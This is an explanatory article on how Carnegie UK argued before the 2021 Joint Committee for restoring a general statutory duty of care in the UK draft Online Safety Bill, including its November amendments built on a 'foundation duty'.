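# Carnegie UK and the draft Online Safety Bill before the 2021 Joint Committee

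## The draft Bill, the Joint Committee and Carnegie UK's duty of care

The draft Online Safety Bill was a UK government proposal to make social media companies and search engines legally responsible for reducing harm to their users. The government published it on 12 May 2021 for pre-legislative scrutiny, in which a parliamentary committee examines a draft bill before ministers formally introduce it. One of the Bill's central ideas came from the charitable foundation Carnegie UK, which had argued since early 2018 for a statutory duty of care. This would be a duty under an Act of Parliament to take reasonable steps to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm, enforced by a regulator. Ministers adopted the idea in part, splitting the duty into several narrower ones, and Carnegie UK spent the second half of 2021 trying to persuade the committee that a general duty should be restored.

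### Carnegie UK and its proposal

The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie UK Trust in 1913 to improve the well-being of people in Great Britain and Ireland. By November 2021 it was publishing as Carnegie UK. Three people did its work on online harm. Lorna Woods, Professor of Internet Law at the University of Essex, had practised as a solicitor in telecoms, media and technology. William Perrin, a Carnegie trustee and former civil servant, had played a leading role in creating Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie associate, joined them in autumn 2018.

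Woods and Perrin had already worked together in 2016 on a private member's bill about malicious communications, which the MP Anna Turley brought forward in response to the abuse of women in public life. In January 2018 they offered Carnegie a series of unpaid blog posts on how a government might regulate social media, and the first appeared that February.

Woods and Perrin (2019) argued in *Online harm reduction* that a social media company is responsible for a public space it has created, much as a property owner is. The company writes the terms of service, chooses the software and decides how much to spend on enforcing its rules. Those choices affect how users behave, so the company should answer for the results. Parliament had long imposed duties of care on employers and occupiers of property, and Woods and Perrin took the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 as their main model. Under such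 a law, Parliament sets the objective of reducing harm and leaves the means to the companies, which know their own systems. A regulator keeps its application up to date, so Parliament does not have to amend the Act each time a company launches a new feature.

Carnegie's systemic approach meant regulating how a company designs and runs a service rather than individual posts. Woods and Perrin borrowed the method from pollution control. The regulator, companies, users and victims would agree on tests for a harm. The company would run the tests, spend money to reduce the harm, then test again. If the harm did not fall, or the company refused to co-operate, the regulator could impose sanctions, including fines set as a share of turnover. The duty would protect non-users as well as users. Individuals could not complain to the regulator or sue for breach of the duty, though designated bodies could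 bring a "super-complaint". Woods and Perrin favoured Ofcom as the regulator, mainly because a new body would take too long to set up.

In late 2019 the team drafted legislation to implement the proposal. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* had only 60 clauses because it amended the Communications Act 2003, the statute that gave Ofcom most of its powers. Section 2 contained one duty, which applied "so far as is reasonably practicable", a qualification familiar from health and safety law. The duty would bind companies as soon as the Act came into force, even if Ofcom had not yet written its codes of practice, which the drafters thought could take years.

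### One duty in the White Paper, several in the draft

By early 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and the Lords Communications Committee had both endorsed a statutory duty of care. The UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), published on 8 April, promised "a new statutory duty of care", in the singular, for every company in scope. An independent regulator would enforce the duty and issue codes of practice explaining how to comply. A company could depart from a code if it could show its own method worked at least as well. The regulator would expect companies to do what was "reasonably practicable", the same test Carnegie used.

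Woods and Perrin welcomed the plan the same day as "a powerful, systems-based proposal" in Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). Woods has since told a parliamentary committee that she thought her research had inspired the White Paper, according to a UK Parliament transcript. She was a participant, but the dates are consistent with her account. The blog posts came out fourteen months before the White Paper, and two select committees took up the idea in between.

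The government refined its policy in two further documents, in February and December 2020, before it published the draft Bill. On the day of publication, Carnegie UK Trust (2021) counted 145 pages of Bill, 123 of explanatory notes and 127 of impact assessment, and called the draft "a good start" at first glance. However, the draft dropped the single duty of care, and Part 2 of the UK Government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) was headed "duties of care", in the plural.

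### How the draft Bill worked

The draft Bill applied to search engines and to user-to-user services, such as social networks and forums, where people can encounter what other users have posted. It covered these services if they had a significant number of UK users or targeted the UK market. It also covered them if people in the UK could use them and they posed a material risk of significant harm to those people. It exempted email, text messages, internal business systems and sites that carried only comments and reviews.

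The largest or riskiest user-to-user services would have extra duties as "Category 1" services. The Secretary of State was to set the thresholds later, based on number of users and functionalities (what a service lets its users do), and Ofcom would keep the register. So when the draft Bill was published, no company could be certain whether it was in Category 1. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, noted this gap in its analysis, *Government publishes long-awaited Draft Online Safety Bill*.

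Under clause 61, Ofcom would first have to assess the risks of harm across the whole market, looking separately at illegal content, content harmful to children and content harmful to adults. It would also have to identify which characteristics of a service made harm more likely, including its user base, business model and functionalities. From this it would draw up risk profiles, which describe the risks typical of a kind of service, and publish them in guidance to companies under clause 62. In June 2021, Woods, Perrin and Walsh expected this stage to take a year or more after the Bill became law (*The Draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

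Each company then had to assess its own service under clause 7, or clause 19 for search engines. Existing services had three months from the day both Ofcom's report and its guidance were available. New services had to finish before UK users could access them. The company had to consider how likely its users were to meet each type of harmful content, given its algorithms and how quickly and widely material could spread. A video app popular with teenagers, for example, would have had to assess whether adults could use it to search for and contact children. It would also have had to repeat the assessment before making any significant change to its design.

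The safety duties came next, and they differed a good deal in strength.

- **Clause 9, illegal content.** Every user-to-user service had to take proportionate steps to reduce and manage the risks that its own assessment had identified. It needed systems designed to minimise the presence and spread of "priority" illegal content and the time for which it stayed up. Once the company knew of any illegal content, it had to take it down swiftly. Illegal content covered terrorism, child sexual exploitation and abuse, offences against individuals, and any further offences that the Secretary of State specified.
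- **Clause 10, content harmful to children.** This duty applied to services that children were likely to use. It included a similar obligation to reduce risk, and it required systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering the most serious kinds of lawful but harmful material.
- **Clause 11, content harmful to adults.** This applied to Category 1 services only, and it concerned legal material. Ofcom (2021) gave cyberbullying and the encouragement of self-harm as examples. The company had to state in its terms of service how it would deal with such content, make those terms clear and accessible, and apply them consistently.

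Clauses 9 and 10 required a company to reduce harm, while clause 11 required it to publish a policy and follow it. For both children and adults, content counted as harmful if there was a material risk of it having a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on a person "of ordinary sensibilities".

Other duties were meant to protect speech. All services had to have regard to freedom of expression and privacy. Category 1 services also had to publish assessments of how their safety policies affected both, take account of the importance of journalism and of content contributing to democratic debate, and offer journalists a fast complaints route. The main duties were as follows.

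| Duty | Category 1 services | Other user-to-user services | Search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and act on illegal content | Yes (cl. 7, 9) | Yes (cl. 7, 9) | Yes (cl. 19, 21) |
| Assess and act on content harmful to children | If children are likely to use the service (cl. 7, 10) | If children are likely to use the service (cl. 7, 10) | If children are likely to use the service (cl. 19, 22) |
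| Assess content harmful to adults and set terms for it | Yes (cl. 7, 11) | No | No |
| Have regard to free expression and privacy | Yes, with published impact assessments (cl. 12) | Yes (cl. 12) | Yes (cl. 23) |
| Protect democratic and journalistic content | Yes (cl. 13, 14) | No | No |
| Handle reports and complaints, keep records | Yes (cl. 15, 16) | Yes (cl. 15, 16) | Yes (cl. 24, 25) |

Most of these duties were broad, and Ofcom was to supply the detail in codes of practice. A company that took the steps recommended in a code would generally count as complying. For illegal content, Ofcom also had to be satisfied that terrorist and child abuse material was neither prevalent nor persistently present on the service. A company that took other steps had to have regard to the "online safety objectives" in clause 30, a list of design principles such as a higher standard of protection for children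 than for adults. Either House of Parliament could reject a code, and under clause 33 the Secretary of State could direct Ofcom to change one so that it reflected government policy.

If Ofcom believed that a company had broken a duty, it could demand information, commission an expert report and open an investigation. It would first issue a provisional notice, to which the company could respond. Its final decision could order changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. If a failure continued, Ofcom could ask a court to order other businesses, such as payment providers, search engines and advertising networks, to stop serving the company. Senior managers could be criminally liable only for offences connected with Ofcom's requests for information, and the government planned to delay even that liability until after a review.

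### The Joint Committee

Parliament completed the appointment of the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill on 22 July 2021, when the House of Lords agreed the last of a series of motions. The committee's formal minutes list six MPs (Debbie Abrahams, Damian Collins, Darren Jones, John Nicolson, Dean Russell and Suzanne Webb) and six peers (Lord Black of Brentwood, Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Gilbert of Panteg, Baroness Kidron, Lord Knight of Weymouth and Lord Stevenson of Balmacara). Collins took the chair at the first meeting, on 27 July. Several members already knew the subject well. Kidron chaired the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Collins sat on the board of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Both organisations gave evidence to the committee.

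The Committee could summon witnesses and documents, appoint specialist advisers and publish reports, but it could not amend the draft Bill. Its recommendations went to the government, which could accept or reject them when it prepared the final Bill. Carnegie UK therefore had to persuade the government as well as the Committee. The government replied to the Committee on 17 March 2022 in its *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022).

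*Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee* (Walsh, 2021) reports that in little more than three months the members reviewed over 230 written submissions, heard more than 50 witnesses in 11 sessions, held four roundtables and visited Brussels. Carnegie's written evidence was one of those submissions, alongside evidence from Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok, banks, newspapers, children's charities and civil liberties groups. Perrin also appeared in person, on a day when the Committee heard from three academics, the founder of Wikipedia and the Information Commissioner.

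### Timeline, May to December 2021

- **12 May:** The government publishes the draft Bill. Carnegie UK gives a first, broadly favourable response.
- **15 June:** Woods, Perrin and Walsh publish a fuller analysis, which calls for a general safety duty.
- **19–22 July:** The two Houses agree to set up the Joint Committee and ask it to report by 10 December.
- **27 July:** The Committee elects Collins as chair and decides to call for written evidence, with a deadline of 17 September.
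- **20 September:** The Committee orders the publication of Carnegie's written evidence.
- **23 September:** Perrin gives oral evidence.
- **25 October:** Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gives oral evidence.
- **November:** Carnegie UK (2021) publishes its own revision of the draft Bill, built on a general "foundation duty".
- **14 December:** Parliament publishes the Joint Committee's report, and Carnegie UK responds the same day.

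## What Carnegie UK found wrong with the draft

Carnegie UK wanted the government to repair the draft Bill, but it also praised much of it. In June 2021 Woods and colleagues wrote that the draft could become an effective framework, which they considered an achievement for a government working through a national crisis. They welcomed its reliance on risk assessment and called the duties on illegal content and on children "strong, albeit complex". Perrin went further on 23 September. He told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that civil servants and ministers had produced arguably the first national law anywhere to deal properly with social media companies, according to the committee's transcript, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). He said people had thought this impossible four or five years earlier.

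He complained that ministers had then created gaps and complexity by trying to constrain the regime. He compared the draft with the Factory Acts, under which Britain spent some 150 years writing detailed safety rules that people found ways around. Witnesses had already spotted gaps in the Bill after a few months, and lawyers for some of the world's biggest companies would have years to look for more.

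### Content as a stand-in for harm

Carnegie UK objected mainly to the way the draft applied safety duties to types of content, which meant a company first had to decide whether material was illegal, harmful to children or harmful to adults. Carnegie UK argued in its written evidence that this structure "works backwards from proxies for harm". It wanted companies to start from the hazards that a platform's design and business model create or worsen.

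The draft did not make clear whether a company should judge each item of content separately or all of them together. A single post about self-harm, for example, may be legal and too mild to count as harmful under the draft, but the combined effect may be serious if a recommendation system keeps sending a vulnerable person similar posts because they looked at it. Ofcom's codes might have dealt with this problem, but Woods and colleagues thought the codes would arguably apply only once the content had crossed the threshold for harm. A system that caused harm by repeatedly recommending mild material could therefore fall outside the duties.

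Carnegie UK found the same weakness in the draft's treatment of pile-ons. When the brand Yorkshire Tea replied to a critic on Twitter, so many people shared the reply and tagged the critic that messages temporarily swamped the critic's account, though each message could have been harmless on its own. By September Carnegie had a more serious example, the racist abuse of England's black footballers. Some of those messages would have been criminal, but Carnegie doubted that every monkey or banana emoji would be.

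The government partly recognised this problem in its explanatory notes, where it wrote that repeatedly sending a child apparently innocuous content could amount to bullying. Woods and colleagues quoted the passage, but because explanatory notes are not law, they wanted the Bill itself to state that the operation of a platform's systems could reach the threshold.

Carnegie UK also thought that a law built around content would push companies to choose between leaving a post up and taking it down. It quoted the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who listed many other things a company can do, including limiting how far a post spreads, attaching a warning, slowing down sharing and stopping the author earning money from it. In the self-harm example, removing the original post would be disproportionate because its author has no control over how the platform distributes it. On this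 argument, regulating systems would protect speech better than regulating content.

Baroness Kidron asked Perrin whether treating the draft as a "content Bill" had taken attention away from the systems that spread the content. He replied that the draft used content as a "legible proxy" for harm. People grasp content easily, he said, and existing television and radio rules encourage them to think in those terms.

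Two other witnesses gave content more weight. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, wanted Ofcom to have the power to order the removal of harmful material, because removal is the first thing most victims of abuse ask for. Edina Harbinja, who teaches media and privacy law at Aston University, thought the focus on content was right because Parliament had to define precisely what it was restricting. McGlynn's point is harder for Carnegie to answer, because a better recommendation system does little for a woman whose intimate photograph is already online and who needs it taken down. Carnegie's approach allowed for removal, but its evidence said much less about such cases.

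### A broken chain of risk assessment

Carnegie UK called clause 61, under which Ofcom would survey risks across the whole market, "a rare moment of coherence" in a fragmented Bill. It found fault with the next step, in which Ofcom's findings would pass down to the companies. Perrin told the Committee that at this point "the chain is broken".

He identified two breaks in the draft. The first was between the online safety objectives in clause 30, which were the draft's design principles, and Ofcom's risk assessment and risk profiles. The second was between those profiles and each company's assessment of its own service. A company had to take the relevant profile into account, but the draft set no standard for the quality of its assessment. Woods and colleagues pointed out that a company did not even have to act reasonably in deciding whether a risk existed. Ofcom's guidance on the subject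 would not be binding, and the codes of practice needed only to be "compatible" with the clause 30 objectives, which meant little more than not conflicting with them.

This mattered because the later duties depended on the assessment. Under clause 9, for instance, a company had to manage the risks it had identified, so it might have no duty to reduce a risk it had overlooked.

Perrin feared that companies would become "wilfully blind". He described a belief in Silicon Valley that a company does more good than harm overall, which makes particular harms easy to dismiss. Carnegie's written evidence added a commercial motive, citing recent press reports about Facebook. The Wall Street Journal had published internal research on teenage users who had thought about suicide. In Britain 13% of them said that those thoughts went back to Instagram, and in the United States 6% did. The New York Times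 had described an experiment in which Facebook trained an algorithm to demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world". It worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company tried a different approach. The company had studied the problem in both cases, so the reports support Carnegie's claim that internal knowledge is not enough and that an outside body needs to see and judge the assessment.

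Carnegie asked for several changes:

- Companies should take "due account" of Ofcom's risk profile when they assess their services under clause 7.
- Every company should send its assessment to Ofcom automatically. Under the draft, Ofcom would have had to ask for it.
- Category 1 companies should publish their assessments within six months, after agreeing with Ofcom which commercially confidential passages to remove.
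- The government should strengthen the link between the codes and the clause 30 objectives.

The first change, adding the word "due", was modest. It would not have specified how thorough a company had to be, and Carnegie's proposed wording still referred to such factors "as appear to be appropriate". Carnegie cited modern slavery statements, in which companies report on forced labour in their supply chains, as a precedent for publication. But Darren Jones, a Labour member of the Committee, told the witnesses that people widely regarded those statements as "hopeless". Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics replied that risk assessments needed minimum standards and a clear link to enforcement, neither of which Carnegie's September wording fully supplied.

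### Clause 11 and the words "dealt with"

Clause 11 covered legal content harmful to adults, and Carnegie UK considered it the weakest of the safety duties. It required a Category 1 company to specify in its terms of service how such content would be "dealt with". Carnegie objected that the phrase had "no qualitative meaning". A company could deal with racist abuse by removing it, promoting it or deciding to do nothing. Clause 10 required companies to "mitigate and effectively manage" risks to children. Carnegie concluded from the comparison that the government had made clause 11 weak on purpose.

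Carnegie UK's concern about a vague verb had a precedent. At the time, Ireland's data protection regulator was claiming to have "handled" complaints on which it had made no decision.

Other parts of the clause made the problem worse. The Secretary of State could designate some legal material as "priority content", but this would only require companies to mention it in their terms. Companies had to apply those terms "consistently", whereas the government had earlier promised "effectively, consistently and transparently". Consistent enforcement, Woods and colleagues said, "could well mean badly or not at all". Search engines had no equivalent duty, so nothing in the draft obliged them to act on antisemitic suggestions in a search box.

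Carnegie accepted that companies should have some freedom here. A forum that wanted an "anything goes" culture could warn people before they entered and give them tools to filter what they saw. Carnegie objected that clause 11 dealt with terms of service and ignored earlier design choices, such as financial incentives and recommendation systems, that affect what people post and see.

The clause might still have had some value. In one exchange, John Nicolson, an SNP member of the Committee, said he had repeatedly reported a homophobic insult to Twitter, which told him that it did not breach the company's standards, even after he quoted those standards back. A duty on Twitter to apply its own terms consistently would have let Ofcom challenge that response, but Twitter could still have rewritten the terms to permit the insult.

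Harbinja criticised the clause from the opposite side. She thought "legal but harmful" was too vague and would lead nervous companies to remove lawful speech. If a harm was serious enough, she argued, Parliament should make it illegal. Lord Gilbert, a Conservative peer, was also drawn to starting with the criminal law, because it would give platforms certainty about what to take down. Perrin was wary of "criminalising huge swathes of speech" to support the regime, and he doubted that the police, prosecutors and courts could cope with the number of cases. He said that in broadcasting and advertising, the criminal law deals with the worst cases and a regulator judges the rest.

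In September Carnegie offered no replacement wording for clause 11. It expected a general duty to serve the same purpose, and in the meantime it asked the government to name its intended priority content by the end of 2021. It also wanted Ofcom to give an early estimate of the Category 1 threshold, and argued that a small service should be able to qualify on risk alone. Its example was Kik, a messaging app with few British users that had reportedly featured in 1,100 reports of child abuse to police in England and Wales.

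### The Secretary of State's powers

In an annex to their June analysis, Woods and colleagues listed more than 30 provisions that gave the Secretary of State a role. Some were routine, such as a requirement that Ofcom consult the minister. In September the team concentrated on four that they thought threatened Ofcom's independence, which Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021), in *Secretary of State's powers and the draft Online Safety Bill*, set out as powers to:

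- set strategic priorities for Ofcom (clauses 57 and 109);
- choose priority content for the safety duties (clauses 41 and 47);
- direct Ofcom to change a code of practice to reflect government policy (clause 33);
- give Ofcom guidance on how to carry out its functions (clause 113).

Carnegie UK called the last two "simply egregious" and asked the government to delete both clauses. It based its argument on practice in broadcasting. Under the Communications Act 2003, Parliament sets objectives for Ofcom's broadcasting codes and leaves Ofcom to write the codes. A later Act lets ministers direct Ofcom on some matters but excludes its content rules. The UK had also joined a Council of Europe declaration that broadcasting regulators should be free of political influence.

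Perrin, who had spent about half his career in government, told the Committee that a minister with these powers might face "temptations" to interfere with speech for political convenience, particularly around an election. He also noted that Ofcom had gently warned in its submission that ministerial intervention could undermine the legal basis for some of its decisions.

Carnegie overstated one part of its case. In its September post, it claimed that the draft made no attempt to provide for parliamentary scrutiny of clauses 33 and 113. But according to the June annex, a code changed under clause 33 would go before Parliament with Ofcom's explanation, and ministers would also have to lay their clause 113 guidance before Parliament. The minister also had to give reasons for a direction and could not require a particular step. It would have been more accurate to object that Parliament would see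 the result but would not have to approve the direction, and that the minister could repeat the direction until satisfied.

Jones suggested to Perrin that ministers would probably argue that the internet changes fast and they need to update priorities without passing a new Act. The government's delegated powers memorandum for the *Online Safety Bill* made a similar general argument. This is a fair reason for allowing new priorities, but it does not justify letting a minister make Ofcom's code match government policy.

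Carnegie wanted to keep the flexibility but have Ofcom, rather than the Secretary of State, initiate later changes. The Secretary of State would propose the first priorities, with supporting research, and put them in the Bill for Parliament to debate. Once the regime was running, any new priority would have to begin with evidence from Ofcom. Ofcom would consult Parliament, the Secretary of State and others, then send the Secretary of State a report to turn into regulations, which both Houses would have to approve. Under the draft Bill, only the first set of regulations needed that approval, and later sets would take effect unless one House objected. Carnegie's proposal would still let ministers give Ofcom broad strategic priorities every three years, so long as they kept out of decisions on content.

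Carnegie UK's *Simplifying and strengthening the draft Online Safety Bill* turned this plan into amendments in November. The amendments deleted clause 33 and replaced clause 113 with a statement that Ofcom had "complete discretion" in carrying out its functions. Ministers would publish Ofcom's budget several years ahead and would need a Commons select committee's consent to make or end certain Ofcom appointments. Carnegie UK said it was not sure the law could compel a minister to make regulations after Ofcom had recommended them. If it could not, a minister could still block a new priority by failing to make the regulations.

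Harbinja shared Carnegie's worry about ministers but did not want Ofcom to choose the priorities either, because a regulator is not a lawmaker. Lord Gilbert suggested a permanent joint committee of Parliament to oversee the regulators and look for gaps in the law, and Perrin agreed. In July 2023, *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* still objected to ministerial interference in the regulation of speech (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2023).

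### Advertising, fraud and harm to society

*DCMS Select Committee* (2021) was Carnegie UK's parallel submission to the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport. In it, Carnegie UK noted the irony that the government had changed "online harms" to the broader-sounding "online safety" in the Bill's name while narrowing the project to a specific set of harms.

The clearest omission was paid advertising, which clause 39 excluded. Carnegie feared that this would exempt the systems that target advertisements as well as the content of the advertisements. The existing rules for video-sharing platforms covered advertising, but the new regime would replace them. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulator, could continue to judge the content of advertisements, but its penalties were weak. Carnegie therefore wanted Ofcom to act as a backstop and take responsibility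 for how platforms place and target advertisements.

The exclusion also left a gap in the government's plans for fraud. Just before publication, ministers had promised to cover scams in users' own posts, such as fake romances and investment offers. They left out fraud through advertising, emails and cloned websites, arguing that the Bill concerned user-generated content. A criminal could therefore escape the regime by paying to promote a scam. Carnegie wanted the Bill to cover fraudulent advertising, as did the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England, the City of London Police and two Commons committees. To avoid overloading Ofcom, Carnegie proposed "interlocking regulation", in which a specialist body such as the Financial Conduct Authority would bring Ofcom evidence of a problem.

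Harm to society was more contentious. The draft mainly addressed harm to individuals, but Carnegie argued that a large volume of hateful speech could do more damage than the total harm to the people it targeted. Perrin asked the Committee to imagine a mainstream platform that was openly racist but stayed within the law. It would drive people of colour out of public discussion, a harm the draft did not easily cover. He said Ofcom already makes judgments about social standards in broadcasting, and its latest research showed the public growing less worried about swearing and more worried about discrimination.

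Harbinja replied that human rights law protects individuals. She asked how anyone would define a harmed group or give it redress, and whether blasphemy would count. Collins pressed her on racist abuse aimed at a whole group, and she agreed that it was a serious concern but said it went well beyond the internet. Her question about definition was a good one, and Carnegie had not answered it in its September evidence.

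Carnegie UK also criticised the draft's handling of disinformation. In March 2021 Jones asked the Prime Minister to confirm that the Bill would contain enough power to tackle collective harms, including threats to democracy, and he replied, "Yes, I can." Woods and colleagues could not find that power in the draft. Clause 112 let ministers tell Ofcom to ask companies for a public statement about a threat, but it set no minimum standard for the response. Clause 13, which protected democratic content, might even have required platforms to protect political falsehoods spread by a hostile state.

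Perrin proposed a narrow solution in which the intelligence services, police or public health directors would pass their professional assessments of disinformation threats to the companies under a regulator's supervision. Nicolson objected that this would give them a lot of power. Perrin answered that government was already using such power through a counter-disinformation cell in the culture department, which had no statutory accountability and kept no log of its messages to companies for others to inspect. He wanted to put the cell on a statutory footing, and Carnegie's written evidence added a duty to report to Parliament. The plan still gave state bodies a role in identifying dangerous speech, which is in some tension with Carnegie's case against ministerial interference. As a safeguard, professionals would make the assessments and others could inspect what they had done.

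### A general duty, in a form still undecided

Carnegie consistently proposed an overarching duty of care as the remedy for most of these faults, but its account of what should happen to the three existing safety duties changed during 2021. In June, Woods and colleagues suggested restoring a general duty and keeping the existing three beneath it. In July, the University of Essex's *Duty of care team responds to draft online safety bill* (2021) described the same analysis as a proposal to combine the three into "a single overarching requirement". In its September evidence, Carnegie asked for a general duty "under which all other duties should sit", and for simpler versions of the others.

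Collins asked Perrin whether he wanted an overarching duty as well as the specific requirements. "We do not know yet," Perrin said, adding that Woods was working on several options. One started from an amendment by the 5Rights Foundation and would extend the breadth of clause 61 to the companies' own assessments. Another was to "delete the bit in the middle", insert a general duty and then limit it carefully. Perrin found this tempting but simplistic.

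Debbie Abrahams, a Labour MP, asked why the government had left such a duty out. Perrin guessed that ministers wanted to avoid overregulating the internet, which he thought was a good aim. His main argument for a general duty was that it would last, as the one in the Health and Safety at Work Act had since 1974. McGlynn and Livingstone supported the idea, while Harbinja rejected the comparison with health and safety law. When Lord Knight asked whether individuals should be able to enforce the duty in the civil courts, Perrin said that this would favour people with the money to sue. He understood that individuals could still bring a claim for negligence.

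## How Carnegie UK's amendments would have restored a general duty

Carnegie UK published its amendments on 10 November 2021, a month before the Joint Committee was due to report. They settled the question Perrin had left open in September. Carnegie kept the draft's duties on illegal content and on children, but set them on top of a new general duty, called the foundation duty. In *The Online Safety Bill*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2021) argued that the draft was already almost too complex to be good regulation and would get worse as Parliament amended it. They worried that civil servants would defend the existing text because of the work already put into it. To show that the Bill could be restructured, Carnegie supplied a list of amendments with explanatory notes and a full version of the Bill incorporating them.

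### Objectives and a wider definition of harm

New clause 1A would have put four "online safety objectives" at the front of the Bill. The first was to protect citizens adequately from harm arising from the operation of online services, which companies would have a duty of care to make safe by design. The others were to give children a higher level of protection, to preserve public health, safety and national security, and to safeguard free expression and privacy. Ofcom would have had to use its powers to attain these objectives. Clause 30 of the draft already used the name "online safety objectives" for its design principles, so Carnegie renamed those the "Safer Systems and Processes Principles".

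New clause 3A then defined harm, which in the draft had meant only physical or psychological harm. Carnegie's definition had four parts:

- physical, psychological or economic harm to an individual;
- harm to public safety, public health and national security;
- harm to relations between people who share a characteristic protected by the Equality Act 2010, such as race or religion, and people who do not;
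- harm to democratic debate or to the integrity of elections.

Harbinja had asked in September how anyone would define a harmed group. The third part gave a partial answer, because equality law already lists the characteristics, but it included no test for deciding when relations between groups had been harmed.

According to the UK Parliament transcript, Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State responsible for the Bill, had told the Committee on 4 November that societal harm was too hard to define in law. But the draft already dealt with such harm in clauses 13 and 112, on democratic content and threats to the public. Carnegie UK took some of its wording from the draft and some from Ofcom's reports and prosecutors' guidance on election offences.

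Clause 3A covered types of harm but not how serious a harm had to be. Carnegie dealt with seriousness in an amendment to clause 46 that excluded anything trivial or "mere offence", a lower threshold than the draft Bill's "significant" adverse impact. But clause 46 defined content harmful to adults, whereas the foundation duty referred to harms in general, so it is unclear whether the threshold would have applied to that duty.

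### The foundation duty

New clause 4A would have required every provider of a regulated service to take appropriate and reasonable steps to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms arising through the operation of its service. Providers would have had to base those steps on their risk assessments and take particular account of the priority harms listed in a new Schedule 3A. The duty would have applied to search engines and user-to-user services of any size.

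Most of the qualifying words limited the duty. "Appropriate" allowed the steps to differ between services. A forum whose members had knowingly joined for rough argument would not need the same measures as a video app for families, and a search engine could take steps suited to search. "Reasonable" limited how much a company had to do, so it would not be in breach just because someone had come to harm. Carnegie chose "reasonable" because other statutory duties of care had made it familiar.

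The words "reasonably foreseeable" would have limited which harms a company had to deal with. A company would not have had to guard against something nobody could have predicted, but failing to notice an obvious danger would have been no excuse. Carnegie UK's *Is the regime systemic?* traced the pairing of reasonable steps with foreseeable harm to tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

The phrase "arising through the operation of its service" connected the harm to how the company ran its business. It covered recommendation systems and advertisement targeting as well as the material users posted. Carnegie thought the phrase would cover advertising systems even if Parliament kept the content of advertisements outside the Bill, though it also proposed deleting that exclusion.

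Under Carnegie's amendments, as under the draft Bill, a company might escape responsibility for a risk that its own assessment missed, so Carnegie proposed a higher standard for the assessment.

### One risk assessment and a check on rights

The draft required three separate risk assessments, so a company had to understand a risk before it knew which assessment should cover it. New clause 4B would have replaced them with one. The company would first establish whether children were likely to use its service, then assess the likely harms "systematically and comprehensively", with proper regard to Ofcom's guidance and risk profiles.

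The clause listed the factors a company had to consider, including users' ages, the business model, how fast material spreads, and the features that let adults find and contact children. The company also had to consider whether a feature affected some users differently. Carnegie had in mind both people at greater risk of harm and people whom a feature might turn into bullies.

In each assessment, the company would have to explain its method and assumptions, set out a plan for reducing the risks and describe how it would check whether the plan had worked. It would send the assessment to Ofcom as soon as possible after finishing it. Ofcom could require a new assessment, and under an amendment to clause 80 it could treat work done "without adequate care" as a failure to comply. This was much firmer than Carnegie's September proposal, which had mainly added the word "due" to the draft. However,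 the amendments left out Carnegie's earlier request that the largest companies publish their risk assessments.

Companies would have to publish a separate assessment of how their service affected free expression and privacy. Carnegie intended it to show whether the service itself damaged those rights and whether the company had gone too far in reducing risk. Ofcom would have to describe the likely effects on both rights in its risk profiles.

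### What stayed and what went

| Provision in the draft Bill | What Carnegie UK did with it |
|---|---|
| Duties on illegal content (cl. 9, 21) | Kept them |
| Duties on content harmful to children (cl. 10, 22) | Kept them |
| Separate risk assessments (cl. 7, 19) | Replaced them with one assessment |
| Duty on content harmful to adults (cl. 11) | Deleted it and relied on the foundation duty |
| Duties on free expression and privacy (cl. 12, 23) | Replaced them with a published impact assessment for every service |
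| Duties on democratic and journalistic content (cl. 13, 14) | Kept them, but applied them to services that Ofcom selected on the basis of risk |
| Categories of service (cl. 59, 60, Schedule 4) | Deleted them and relied on Ofcom's risk profiles |

New clause 4D would have kept one part of clause 11, the requirement that companies publish their terms for dealing with harm. Companies would have had to enforce those terms "effectively and consistently", whereas the draft required only consistency.

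Woods and colleagues said that the redraft removed "crude categories of companies based purely on size". This was a little unfair to the government, because the Category 1 thresholds would also have depended on what a service let its users do. Carnegie would instead have adjusted the burden through the risk profiles, and it pointed out that low-risk businesses do relatively little to meet their general duty under health and safety law. Even so, its simpler Bill would have required every small forum in scope to publish an assessment of its effect on free expression and privacy, which the draft required only of Category 1 services.

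### A search for suicide information under both texts

Perrin gave the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill an example that shows how much difference the foundation duty would have made. An adult searches Google for information about suicide. None of the results glorifies it, but an algorithm registers the interest and sends the person more of the same. Perrin said the harm often lies in this repetition rather than in any single page.

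Under the draft, a search engine had no duty to act if the material was lawful and the user was an adult. A Category 1 social network that recommended the same material could have complied with clause 11 by assessing it and announcing that it was allowed. A smaller network outside Category 1 would have had no duty to protect the adult.

Under Carnegie's text, Ofcom would first examine whether the characteristics of search engines created a risk of harm, and publish a risk profile. The search company would then assess how its own design increased or reduced that risk. Clause 3A covered psychological harm to an individual, and the company could hardly call that harm unforeseeable if Ofcom's profile had described it.

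The company would then have to take appropriate and reasonable steps. It might stop treating a search about suicide as a reason to recommend more content about it, or show a helpline before the results. It would not necessarily have to remove the pages, which might be useful to a researcher or a bereaved relative. It would have to consider how its changes affected free expression and check whether the changes had worked.

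Clause 4A did not specify how much the company had to do. Ofcom's code of practice would recommend steps, and a company that preferred another method would have to explain why it was at least as effective. The duty is harder to apply if the person in the example searches on one service and receives the recommendations on another. Clause 4B would have required companies to consider how people use services together, but Carnegie described this as a provisional attempt to address the problem.

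### The unfinished parts

The most important gap in the amendments was Schedule 3A, which was meant to list the priority harms. Carnegie wanted Parliament to put these harms in the Bill itself, so that companies would know what to tackle first and Ofcom could start work sooner. But the schedule contained only the note "to be drafted", so readers could not tell whether repeatedly recommending suicide material would have been a priority harm.

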